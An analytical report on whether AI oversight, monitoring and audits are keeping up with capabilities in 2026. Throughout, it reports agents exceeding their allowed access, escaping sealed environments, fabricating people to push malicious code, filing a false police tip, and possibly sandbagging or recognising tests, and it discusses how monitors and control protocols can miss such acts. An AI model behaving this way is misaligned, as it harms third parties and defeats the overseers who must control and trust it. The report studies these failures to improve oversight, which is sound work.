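AISI names three of the properties, and the one in the last row is an inference from them. The property for external actions matters mostly for tests before release, because good behaviour in a test is weak evidence if the model behaves well only in tests. It matters less after release, since a command that deletes a database table has the same effect whether or not the agent thinks someone is testing it.

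Current oversight techniques largely work, and AISI thinks developers could still benefit from using them more. But *Loss of Oversight* concludes that the foundations of these techniques are likely to erode without intervention, and AISI considers newer methods too immature to make up for the loss. The paper identifies more than twenty ways oversight could degrade. Developers don't routinely track many of the properties involved, so some of the loss could go unnoticed.

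The experts disagreed about whether models will stop reasoning in text. A "latent reasoning" model reasons entirely in its internal state, leaving no reasoning for a person to read. If such models replace today's, one of the strongest sources of oversight will disappear.

They also disagreed about whether monitoring actions, backed by a control protocol that can block or undo them, would be enough to prevent harm. This affects how much the loss of readable reasoning would matter. A monitor that sees only actions can stop the billing agent from deleting a table, but it may not show whether the agent made a mistake or was covering up a failed test, which affects whether the company should use that agent again. People who think blocking bad actions is enough need not worry much about losing the chain of thought, while those who doubt it will want strong evidence, before release, that the model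 is trustworthy.

Developers test models with honeypots, staged situations that give a model an opportunity to misbehave, but some experts doubted that the results mean much. Developers can also train a model to be honest or to make its reasoning clearer, but experts disagreed about whether the training would still work in real use.

Interviews with 25 people can show where experts disagree, but not how fast anything is changing. AISI has since tracked the properties in its tests of models before release, and in December 2026 Taylor and colleagues reported that many of these properties are weakening, some faster than they had anticipated. That is a warning about future monitoring, but it doesn't by itself prove that current monitors catch less.

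In a personal comment on *Loss of Oversight*, Jordan Taylor, lead author on both studies, called current oversight "pretty decent" because people can usually catch AI systems that deliberately do something bad. But Taylor also thought that overseers might be "playing on easy-mode today" and that their task would probably get harder as models become more capable.

### How long the incidents went unnoticed

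On 28 July 2026, AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers from one of its test systems. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute had been comparing seven models on a hacking challenge. In 10 of 122 runs, agents had taken 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5. In the worst, the agent tried to put malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press the maintainer into accepting it, but the maintainer refused. AISI ended every run within an hour of the alert and found no resulting harm, though it admitted that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

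The activity had begun on 25 July, so it lasted up to three days. AISI had no monitor on the evaluation as it ran, and the alert came from general security monitoring.

Anthropic took much longer to find some of its own incidents. After OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had broken out of a test environment, Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of its hacking tests and found three cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The models had been told that they had no internet access, but an outside partner had misconfigured the tests. The search missed some records, which Anthropic found in August while gathering material for METR. These included a fourth incident, which dated from January.

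Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) disclosed further cases in October. Claude had exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, reached data behind a fee or an access token, and got around limits on its web tool. Some of the websites belonged to American government agencies. The company described the real-world impact as minimal and the behaviour as much less severe than in the earlier hacking tests.

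On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, submitted a false tip through a form on a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Its task was to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the website marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to police, who learned of it only when Anthropic told them in October. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic* (2026).

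*OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026) describes an incident at OpenAI on 20 September, when an agent in training reached the internet from an environment that was supposed to prevent it. An alert went off about 12 minutes after the agent first got online, and a member of staff acknowledged it three minutes later. The training run should then have stopped automatically, but it didn't. Staff stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after the alert.

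| Incident in 2026 | Began | Came to light | Delay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unauthorised access by an early Claude Opus 4.6 | January | August | About seven months |
| False police tip | 18 July | By 7 October, when police were told | Up to 81 days |
| AISI's hacking tests | 25 July | 28 July | Up to three days |
| OpenAI's training run | 20 September | 20 September | 12 minutes |

The delays get shorter down the table, but this is poor evidence that detection improved over the year. If an agent did something in September that takes seven months to discover, nobody will know about it until the following April. Recent incidents can appear in the table only if someone found them quickly, and incidents that nobody ever finds don't appear.

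The difference in monitoring explains the pattern better. OpenAI monitored the run in real time, and its monitors raised an alert within minutes. Anthropic had monitored some high-risk evaluations in real time, but for most it ran automated reviews on a sample of records afterwards. If a review covered a hypothetical 5 percent of the records, it would have a 95 percent chance of missing a single problematic one.

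### Were the remedies missing or unused?

AISI could have prevented much of its incident with tools it already had. All its other evaluations used fine-grained network controls, which let an agent reach some addresses and not others, but AISI left them out of the hacking tests to make those tests more realistic. Open internet access was standard in such tests at the time, as Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) notes, but it no longer is. AISI had judged the risk acceptable with earlier models and says it "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as capabilities advanced", a delay that had no technical cause.

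AISI had to build the real-time monitoring it added, but Anthropic was already using the method on some of its evaluations.

OpenAI's monitoring was mostly unused too. Before the summer, OpenAI focused monitoring on the activities it considered riskiest, which were internal use of its most advanced models and their main training runs. It did not monitor every run in which a model used tools. By 18 August it required monitoring for all tool-using evaluations and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) with models at or above a set level of capability. It had also improved the monitors.

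Anthropic had relied largely on the configuration of the test environment to contain models, and had no other safeguard if that configuration was wrong. The company now asks outside testers to verify before every evaluation that the environment is sealed, to tell the model explicitly what is off limits, and to run a monitor that can end the exercise. These measures required little invention. Anthropic did have to build its new classifier, but had it running within about a month of disclosing the first incidents.

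The false police tip is harder to classify. Anthropic responded by switching off live internet access for all its internal evaluations, which it could always have done. But Bot Mutiny reports that access will stay off until Anthropic confirms that its monitoring can "reliably catch behaviors like these". The agent's instructions banned several things, such as creating accounts, but not submitting forms. A monitor would therefore have had to recognise that this form was sensitive and that the agent had made up its contents, which takes more judgement than noticing that an agent has broken out of a sealed environment. Anthropic evidently wasn't yet confident that its monitors could do this.

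Containment also had a technical gap. In the July incident, OpenAI's models escaped a sealed environment through a previously unknown flaw, so checking the configuration would not have stopped them. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published in October, describes training and testing the company's frontier models in offline environments with several layers of isolation, and using its strongest models to look for weaknesses in those environments. Training agents offline to use online services is hard, because engineers presumably have to build substitutes for those services.

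The failed automatic stop in September was also a technical problem, since the tool itself didn't work and people hadn't simply neglected to use it. OpenAI now has a central system that tracks its models' work across its research computers. OpenAI's *Control Room* reports that the system halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop it. Engineers designed the system to keep working when other systems fail, and to stop the models if it does fail.

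The two and a half hours in September began with the alert, but the new system's 35 seconds begin with the decision to stop the agent. If staff take two hours to decide, the new system stops the agent two hours and 35 seconds after the alert. A faster switch therefore helps only if people act on the alert or a program makes the decision for them. By September, OpenAI already had the rule about pausing within 30 minutes, which would seem to cover an agent on the open internet. Under that rule, the run should have ended about two hours sooner.

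| Remedy | Available before the incident? | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AISI's network controls for hacking tests | Yes, in its other evaluations | Unused |
| Real-time monitoring of evaluations at AISI | Yes, in use elsewhere | Mostly unused |
| OpenAI's wider monitoring of tool use | Yes, on the runs it considered riskiest | Mostly unused |
| Anthropic's extra layers of containment | Mostly | Mostly unused |
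| Monitoring that reliably catches acts like the false tip | Doubtful | Probably missing |
| Containment that withstands unknown flaws | Only in part | Partly missing |
| OpenAI's central stop | An earlier automatic stop failed | Missing in working form |

A technique can look available in hindsight when applying it to thousands of different evaluations would have taken developers months. The incidents at Anthropic and AISI can also make the tools look worse than they are, because both were running models with their usual protections against hacking turned off. These incidents show how the models behaved in unusual test conditions and are weak evidence of how often a customer's agent would do the same.

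### Safeguards against misuse

The strongest case that oversight is keeping up comes from misuse safeguards, which stop people from getting dangerous help from a model, such as instructions for a weapon. These safeguards serve a different purpose from monitoring an agent for its own misconduct, but both use similar methods, including classifiers that check a model's inputs and outputs as it works.

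AISI's 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* compared two models released six months apart. For certain kinds of malicious request, its expert testers needed 40 times as much effort to defeat the newer model's safeguards. Finding a general method of defeating them took minutes for the earlier model and several hours for the later one. The same report estimates that the length of hacking tasks AI can complete was doubling about every eight months, a factor of only 1.7 in six months.

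The two factors measure different things, so they can't show that safeguards improved 24 times as fast as capability. The comparison also covers only one pair of models and the types of request that developers guard most heavily. AISI found that safeguards varied in quality from model to model and that every system it tested had vulnerabilities. Several hours of an expert's time is also a modest obstacle for a determined group. Still, the result is evidence against the idea that protective tools always fall behind, because protection improved very quickly where developers put effort into guarding against a clear danger.

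Safeguards also need less computing than they did. Anthropic's 2025 paper *Constitutional Classifiers* reported that its safeguards added 23.7 percent to the computing the model required. Its 2026 successor, *Constitutional Classifiers++*, used a light check on all traffic and sent only suspicious exchanges to a heavier one. Combined with detectors that read the model's internal activity, this approach used one-fortieth of the computing needed by a single classifier that read every exchange in full. The new system refused only 0.05 percent of ordinary traffic and held up well in more than 1,700 hours of attempts to defeat it. In both papers Anthropic was reporting on its own product, but the saving follows from the design, as in the example of the million commands.

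Monitoring AI agents still takes a fair amount of computing. OpenAI estimated in August 2026 that its new system added roughly 20 percent to the computing used by the work it monitored, although the figure varied considerably by type of work. Judging a long session of commands and results takes more work than judging a single question and answer, so the computing needed to monitor agents may not fall as fast as it does for chat.

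### Adoption lag and invention lag

Most of the delay in the 2026 incidents was adoption lag. Anthropic's models were getting into other organisations' systems by January at the latest, and the company had real-time blocking in place for its internal hacking tests in August. The lag was therefore at least seven months, though a few evaluations had live monitoring earlier. For comparison, American railways took 21 years to fit automatic couplers. But if demand for oversight doubles every four months, as METR's time horizons would suggest, it would more than triple in seven months.

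Once the incidents were known, all three organisations moved quickly. Anthropic and OpenAI had new monitoring running within weeks, and AISI reported on its changes on 1 October, while acknowledging that work remained. As with the steamboat laws, the response came after things had gone wrong. Its speed also suggests that developers could have acted months earlier if they had looked for the problem. Anthropic had made security a company-wide priority in April, but it says it overlooked evaluations in that work, especially those run by outside partners.

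These three organisations are also among the most likely to adopt oversight tools quickly, because they have specialist staff and had just been embarrassed in public. The company with the billing agent lacks both the staff and that incentive, so it could easily take longer to adopt them.

The delay in inventing tools has been short so far. For most of the failures in 2026, engineers already had a suitable method or built one within weeks or months. The exceptions are containment that holds against unknown flaws and monitors that can judge whether a permitted action is appropriate in context. Developers have made progress on containment, but nobody can test a barrier against every possible flaw.

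The lag is likely to grow if models lose the properties that present methods need, such as readable reasoning. Replacements have to work before that happens, and AISI judged in May that the candidates were not ready. The December results suggest that there may be less time to prepare them than AISI had thought. How serious this becomes depends largely on whether monitoring models' actions is enough to prevent harm, and AISI's experts disagreed about that. If it is enough, developers already have much of what they need and mainly have to use it everywhere. If it isn't, they will need much better methods of reading a model's internal computations, which faster adoption of present tools won't provide.

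## Are outside audits keeping pace?

Most of what outsiders know about the incidents of 2026 comes from the organisations that were running the agents. An audit should let people check a developer's account without having to trust the developer. By December 2026 outside reviewers had examined the safety claims of several frontier developers, but only at a developer's invitation or from documents it had chosen to publish. No American law yet required a developer to give outside auditors access.

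### What an audit system needs

An auditor needs access to internal records and models, just as British insurers' engineers had to look inside boilers to find corrosion. The tests have to measure the same thing the developer makes claims about. Without agreed standards, one company's "low" risk may be another's "high". Auditors also need training and independence from the company they examine. Outsiders have to be able to read the findings, and a bad finding has to have consequences for the developer, or the developer can ignore the audit.

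| Requirement | State at the end of 2026 |
| --- | --- |
| Access | Close to an employee's for one auditor at Anthropic, much less at other developers, and voluntary everywhere |
| Valid tests | Many are too easy for current models, and none can rule out hidden misbehaviour |
| Agreed standards | Methods borrowed from other industries, but no common pass mark |
| Trained, independent auditors | A few small groups, some with close ties to developers |
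| Publication | Conclusions are usually public, but much of the evidence is not |
| Consequences | Fines for not publishing plans or reporting incidents, but none for a poor audit |

### METR's review of Anthropic

In August 2026 Anthropic published a 186-page risk report covering February to July. One of its subjects was misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. A commentary on the report, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that Anthropic had raised its rating of misalignment risk in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", and that it had taken eleven months to notice a gap in a safety classifier.

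Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) bases its case on misalignment on eight claims. Three of these are that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, that the company would very likely have noticed severe misalignment across all situations, and that safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe from misalignment that appears only in some situations.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this case for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and call their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part of the review, but it redacted nothing. METR made minor changes after Anthropic commented and kept all its conclusions.

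METR's best guess was that the risk was low, as Anthropic had said, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, rather than because Anthropic's training or safeguards would prevent one. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. The internal version included examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one, and these led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than public evidence suggested.

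METR's reason matters because it can expire. Let $M$ mean that a model is misaligned and $C$ that it causes a catastrophe. If only a misaligned model would do so, then

$$P(C) = P(M) \times P(C \mid M).$$

An audit that relies on a model's limited capability has to be repeated whenever capability grows. Suppose, as an invented example, that a model has a 10 percent chance of being misaligned and, if misaligned, a 0.1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. The overall risk is then 1 in 10,000. If misaligned, a more capable successor might have a 5 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, which would raise the overall risk to 1 in 200 even though the chance of misalignment is the same. Evidence about alignment or well-tested safeguards would probably stay valid longer.

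An earlier review had a similar weakness. In March, METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned actions by Claude Opus 4.6 was very low but not negligible, but said it would have been less confident if the public had not already used the model for weeks without a major incident. That evidence is not available before a release, so an audit that needs it cannot inform the decision to release. METR also noticed some minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's alignment tests had missed, and suspected that the model's awareness of being tested had weakened the results.

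### The review of DeepMind's safety case

In 2025, Google DeepMind published a safety case for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro that addressed scheming, in which an AI system covertly pursues aims its developer did not intend. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) reviewed it externally in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*.

Let $H$ mean that the model causes severe harm by scheming, $S$ that it is as good at acting unnoticed as the most skilled humans, and $A$ that it has situational awareness, roughly an understanding of what it is and what surrounds it. DeepMind argued that

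$$H \Rightarrow (S \wedge A), \qquad \neg S \vee \neg A, \qquad \text{therefore } \neg H.$$

The argument is that severe harm requires both abilities and the model lacks at least one, so it can't cause severe harm. The conclusion follows if the premises are true. DeepMind supported the first premise with published work and its own threat analysis, and the second with tests.

Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on the safety case for three months, about four person-months in total. DeepMind clarified its main claim before they began and could comment on a draft near the end, but the reviewers otherwise worked from public documents. They used Assurance 2.0, a method for examining structured safety arguments. Each reviewer first read the case alone and listed concerns, so that nobody's opinion would influence the others. The team then checked the argument's scope and logic, mapped how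 the model could cause harm, weighed the evidence, and wrote three "counter-cases", which are structured arguments that the safety case fails. They set out to show that the system was unsafe, to offset a developer's bias in favour of its own product.

The reviewers had trouble with the scope from the start. DeepMind had not defined severe harm, so the reviewers defined it as losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties from a single incident. DeepMind had also limited the case to "internal deployment", which could mean a research team or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. The reviewers also couldn't tell whether DeepMind had used the case to make a decision or had written it as research.

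The reviewers cited two accidents against the first premise. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in Britain alone. In August 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital released faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million. Both accidents resulted from access to an important system and the failure of ordinary checks, not from exceptional stealth. The Knight Capital loss falls below the reviewers' threshold of $1 billion, but CrowdStrike's is well above it. DeepMind could reply that its argument concerns deliberate sabotage, not accidents, but a saboteur with the same access could presumably have sent out the same update on purpose.

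In the first counter-case, Barrett and colleagues judged that the test results gave moderate support to the claim that the model lacked these abilities on DeepMind's tasks, but only weak support to the claim that it lacked them in real use. DeepMind had not shown that the model wasn't sandbagging (deliberately doing badly). The reviewers add that tests of behaviour alone can't give the assurance such a high-stakes decision needs.

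Another counter-case challenges DeepMind's reasoning about human oversight. DeepMind argued that ordinary oversight stops all but the most skilled human saboteurs, so an AI system would have to be just as skilled to evade similar oversight. But AI systems work faster than employees, can produce more than people can review, and tend to share the same faults. Reviewers also tire of alerts and trust the machine too readily.

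However, DeepMind examined only the product. Regulators in aviation, nuclear power and medical devices also want evidence about the organisation and its procedures, because a product that passes its tests can still become dangerous in a badly run company.

Barrett and colleagues judged the case by the standard for a deployment decision, which is harsh if DeepMind meant it as research. They say the gaps reflect the state of the field rather than a fault unique to DeepMind, and they praise the company for publishing enough for others to criticise. Still, their review appeared about ten months after the Gemini 2.5 Pro model card, and Google had moved on to Gemini 3 by then.

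### Can auditors trust the tests?

The reviewers would have had a problem with the tests even with better access. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Yoshua Bengio and a large group of experts, finds that performance in tests before release does not reliably predict how useful or risky a system is in practice, and calls this the "evaluation gap".

Suppose that an auditor watches the billing agent move 1,000 test databases without a failure. If its true failure rate were 0.3 percent, it would get through all 1,000 with a probability of

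$$0.997^{1000} \approx 0.05,$$

so the auditor can be fairly confident that the rate is lower than that. But this holds only if real databases resemble the test ones. A company's actual records may contain twenty years of odd entries, and an agent that recognises a test may behave better than usual. A further million tests of the same kind would make the number more precise without fixing either problem.

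Tests also become less useful as models improve. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk from AI-automated research was very low. Models had reached the top of the scale on most of the autonomy tests, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff. These employees were judging their own company's product, and the sample was small. If a tenth of the company's researchers had disagreed with the majority, a random sample of 16 would have missed all of them 19 percent of the time.

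In *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap*, Gasser, Mayer-Schönberger and Marco argue that the problem goes deeper than worn-out tests, because the measurements come from the same industry, with the same competitive pressures, as the models. Developers organise their work around public tests, so a better score may show only that a model has become better at the test. OpenAI, for instance, disclosed that parts of several standard tests had got into GPT-4's training data. Gasser and colleagues compare this to Volkswagen, whose engineers wrote software that recognised an emissions test and changed how the car ran. They warn that an AI model could learn to do something similar without anyone telling it to.

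Testing a finished model does not normally change it, so Gasser and colleagues go too far when they write that models absorb the lessons of an evaluation while it is under way. The adaptation happens when developers train the next model on similar tasks or choose between versions by their scores. An outside auditor can limit this by keeping its tests away from the people who train the models. Gasser and colleagues accept that secret tests help but expect them to become less useful over time too. They propose that every major test should lapse unless someone shows that it still measures what it should, and that several evaluators with different incentives should do the measuring.

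Evidence from real use could show that a test had stopped working, but little of it exists. Gasser and colleagues cite a March 2026 report by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which found that monitoring of AI systems after release was underdeveloped and lacked even shared terminology.

### The legal calendar

Governments have started to require disclosure, but compulsory audits are further off. The dates below come from The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), and The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

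| Law | Main duties | When they apply |
| --- | --- | --- |
| California, SB 53 | Publish a safety framework, report incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers | Since January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 72 hours | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Annual independent audits of large frontier developers | From 2028 |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Assessment before sale, incident reports, monitoring after sale | 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 |

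Outsiders can learn what a developer has promised from its published framework, and an audit can show them whether it keeps the promise. SB 315 is the first state law to require an annual audit. The EU's duties apply to AI in sensitive uses, such as hiring, rather than to frontier models as such. An amendment postponed their start dates from August 2026 to December 2027 and from August 2027 to August 2028. New York can fine a developer up to $1 million for a first violation, which is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for the smallest developer the state's law covers.

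Anthropic's recent releases give a sense of how long the wait for an audit is. Illinois's governor signed SB 315 in July 2026, about 17 months before the start of 2028. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026 and Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, or roughly one frontier model every two months. At that rate it would release

$$\frac{17}{2} = 8.5,$$

or eight or nine frontier models, before the first year in which the law requires an audit. If the auditor's report came only at the end of 2028, the wait would be 29 months and the count about fourteen.

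Two releases are too few to establish a rate with much confidence. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced on 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, that the company had paused general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve, so the true number may be lower. But the count leaves out models that Anthropic uses only internally, which also need oversight. If demand for oversight doubles every four months, as METR's time horizons would suggest, it will grow about nineteenfold in 17 months. If it doubles every eight months, it will still more than quadruple.

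The dates could also change again. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, discusses a leaked draft federal bill that Anthropic had shared with Congress. He thinks the draft is not clearly better than passing nothing, because it would override significant parts of state law.

### Can voluntary audits fill the interval?

Voluntary audits have developed much faster than the law. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic supplied unredacted drafts, written answers and interviews with staff. A few months later, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study of whether AI agents inside the companies might go rogue. They gave METR access to their best internal models and those models' raw reasoning. 春夏冬 (2026) reported in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*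 that in October Anthropic gave six METR staff nearly the same access to its internal systems as its own risk team, along with company computers and desks. Anthropic also gave up any veto over the publication of their risk analysis.

METR had greater access for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November. It agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Outsiders could hardly have reached that judgement from public documents. But the review came out almost four months after the date it assessed, and only four days before Anthropic released Fable 5.2.

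METR (2026) now considers regular assessments of a whole company more promising than checks of a single model at release. These would suit fast release schedules better, because an auditor who already knows the company's monitoring and security doesn't have to start again with every model. The work needn't require many auditors either. Suppose four developers each publish two risk reports a year, and each report contains four claims as demanding as DeepMind's. At four person-months per claim, outside review would take 128 person-months a year, or about eleven people working full time. Reviews with deeper access would take more, and people who understand both safety engineering and frontier models are scarce, but finding enough of them is feasible.

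Government tests, such as those AISI runs on models before release, add evidence that developers don't produce themselves. But AISI depends on developers for early access and has no regulatory power to forbid a release.

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) answers "No", arguing that METR has too few staff, lacks real independence, and has no authority over Anthropic that the company couldn't withdraw. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works in a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Accountants with comparable ties to a client would probably have to step aside. METR's published disagreements with Anthropic are some evidence that it can criticise the company despite these ties, but they don't show what it would do if it thought a major release should stop.

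Anthropic gave up its veto over the publication of METR's risk analysis but kept control over much of the evidence. When METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, it could freely publish its main conclusions about risk but not most of its best evidence, which Anthropic withheld to avoid helping competitors. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement instead of Anthropic's, which is an improvement, but they still can't check the reasoning.

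A bad finding also doesn't oblige a developer to do anything. Nathan Calvin, a critic quoted by Mowshowitz, complains that Anthropic's current safety policy dropped the company's earlier commitment to slow down or stop on its own if it couldn't give enough assurance about risk. Amodei defends the change as necessary flexibility. When METR thought the early warning threshold might have been crossed, it could publish its opinion but could not make Anthropic act on it.

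Illinois will not require audits until 2028. Voluntary audits cover part of the time before then, at the developers most willing to accept them, but a developer with something to hide can refuse. The law can end this delay in adopting audits, but it can't give auditors a test that detects when a model is hiding its abilities. Brundage and colleagues also judged that the two highest levels of audit assurance were not yet feasible.

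## Can AI build its own oversight tools in time?

AI systems can write software, run experiments and review other systems' work, so they can help people invent the tools needed to oversee and control AI. Steam engines could not invent safety valves, and electric motors could not redesign factories. This difference is the strongest reason to expect a shorter delay than in the past.

AI also speeds up research on capabilities, however, so the outcome depends on which kind of work it speeds up more. Suppose that AI makes work on oversight tools $g$ times as fast, and that it makes demand for oversight grow $c$ times as fast. A tool that would have taken $L$ months now takes $L/g$, and demand that doubled every $d$ months now doubles every $d/c$. By the arithmetic of delay, the share of demand that the tool covers on arrival is

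$$2^{-\frac{L}{d}\cdot\frac{c}{g}}.$$

With a delay of 12 months and demand for oversight that doubles every six, the tool covers 25 percent of demand. That share rises to 63 percent if AI triples only the speed of oversight work, and falls below 2 percent if AI triples only the growth rate of demand. If AI speeds up both equally, the share stays at 25 percent.

### How automated research changes the gap

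Chan and colleagues describe several ways automated AI research could narrow the oversight gap, the difference between the oversight needed and the oversight achieved. When agents write routine code and run experiments, researchers have more time to review the results. An agent also leaves a much fuller record than an employee, including its commands, its written reasoning and the activity inside the model. A developer can watch an agent continuously, which few employees would tolerate. Agents can also help build better or cheaper automated monitors.

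Other effects would widen the gap. Developers may employ fewer researchers, leaving fewer people to review work. Those who remain may lose the detailed knowledge of the code that they need to find errors. AI may produce results that rest on unfamiliar mathematics. Faster progress leaves less time to think through decisions. And if a handful of people direct a large automated workforce, they will have fewer colleagues to object.

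Some of these effects could either help oversight keep up or put it further behind. A researcher who saves ten hours a week can spend them reviewing agents' work or making the next model more capable, which adds to the need for oversight.

To find out which effects are stronger, Chan and colleagues want developers to measure safety and capability research separately. A developer can test its models on tasks from both fields to see where they improve faster, and survey each team about how much time AI saves. If the team that trains new models reported a speed-up of 60 percent and the safety team 20 percent, the gap between capabilities and oversight would probably be widening. Self-reports are unreliable, though, because people may overrate a new tool, or get used to it and underrate it. Randomised trials that compare people, AI systems and mixed teams on the same tasks would be more reliable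 but much more expensive. Software could also record how many hours researchers spend reviewing AI output, which would show whether the time they save goes into oversight.

### Proofs for 123 software libraries

The clearest evidence that AI can speed up safety work comes from formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a program has a stated property for every possible input, not just the ones tested. Verification used to be laborious. *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025) reports that the proof for seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines for a program of 8,700 lines.

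*LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), by Anthropic and its partner Theorem, describes how Claude proved security properties for 123 open-source libraries, which are collections of code that other programs reuse. All were already in OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests libraries by running them on huge numbers of generated inputs and watching for crashes. The team turned each existing test into a formal statement that the program would exit normally, without a crash, memory error or failed internal check, on any input under 64 megabytes. Claude then wrote a proof, which a proof-checking program called Rocq accepted or rejected. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the proofs cover 239 tests and that the work took a few weeks.

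OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports that the proofs total about 180 million lines. In the process, Claude found and fixed hundreds of bugs that earlier testing had missed.

The guarantee for the 123 libraries covers only their tested entry points, in programs that run one task at a time. It applies to a mathematical model of one type of chip and of the Linux operating system, and doesn't cover hardware that malfunctions.

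A proof that a program never crashes doesn't show that it does the right thing. A billing library that applies every discount twice could still be proved never to crash. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) notes that such mistakes rarely cause the failures that automated tools detect. The seL4 proof established the much stronger claim that the program does what its specification says. Comparing Claude's few weeks with seL4's 20 person-years therefore overstates Claude's advantage, though human experts still could not have produced 239 proofs in a few weeks.

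The method's most direct use in AI oversight is probably containment. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a sealed environment through an unknown flaw. A proof that the software enforcing the barrier has no memory errors would rule out one class of such flaws in advance, which testing cannot do. The method would first have to handle programs that run several tasks at once, as most server software does.

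Proofs help much less with the agent inside the barrier, because nobody can yet write "this agent serves the customer's interests" as a mathematical property of a program. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) argues that as proofs have become easier to produce, the bottleneck has moved to specification and modelling. Tolmach and Klaus work for a company that sells verification, so they have an interest in the remaining work being difficult, but their point follows from the fact that a proof can only establish the property someone wrote down.

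### Can AI choose good experiments?

Most oversight research consists of experiments rather than proofs, and an AI system that chooses experiments badly will waste computing power however quickly it writes code. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well models choose experiments, using eight open-ended problems typical of advanced AI research. Each model designed experiments and drew conclusions from the results, while a separate coding agent, the same for every model, did the programming. Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts and compared the models with the best expert attempt on each problem.

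Jaffe and Sherburn scored efficiency by how much computing power a model needed to match the expert's result. A model that matched it with half the computing power would have twice the expert's "experimental taste". It would learn as much from 100 hours of experiments as the expert would from 200, so better taste has the same effect as more computing power. They tested 20 models released between 2023 and 2026, and they keep the problems secret so that developers can't train models on them.

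TasteVal starts from a given problem, so it doesn't test the choice of what to study. *rTaste* (2026) offers some evidence on that choice. It had agents read a recent paper, propose five small experiments and predict the results. The agents were weaker at judging their own proposals, and a simulated research team did not, on average, propose measurably better experiments than a single agent. Developers also seem to keep this choice for people. METR's study of four companies, which *rTaste* cites, found no sign that agents were setting research priorities or budgets at any of them.

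TasteVal measures a skill that a developer can apply to capabilities as easily as to safety. In the formula above, that skill could raise $c$ as much as $g$.

No published study appears to measure directly how much AI speeds up safety research. In September METR (2026) examined whether Claude Opus 5.5 would dramatically accelerate AI research at Anthropic, but that covers research of every kind. The closest thing to a test of safety research is *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026; unrelated to TasteVal), in which models judged which of two safety research proposals was better. Experienced researchers agreed with the benchmark's answers about 77 percent of the time and Claude Fable 5 agreed 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for random guessing. With only 92 pairs, the margin of error on the model's score is about ten points, so it may be hardly better than guessing.

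That result measures agreement with researchers, who could be wrong, and it concerns judgement rather than speed. A safety team might still work much faster if a model wrote all its code and people chose the projects.

### The part that AI cannot speed up

The main objection to relying on automated safety research is that AI speeds up work whose results someone can check, and it is hard to check whether an AI system is safe. Mathematics shows how fast AI can work when checking is easy. Mathematicians had been working since 2024 on a computer-checkable proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes how Claude wrote one in 11 days. The proof ran to 13 million lines, but a computer could check every step.

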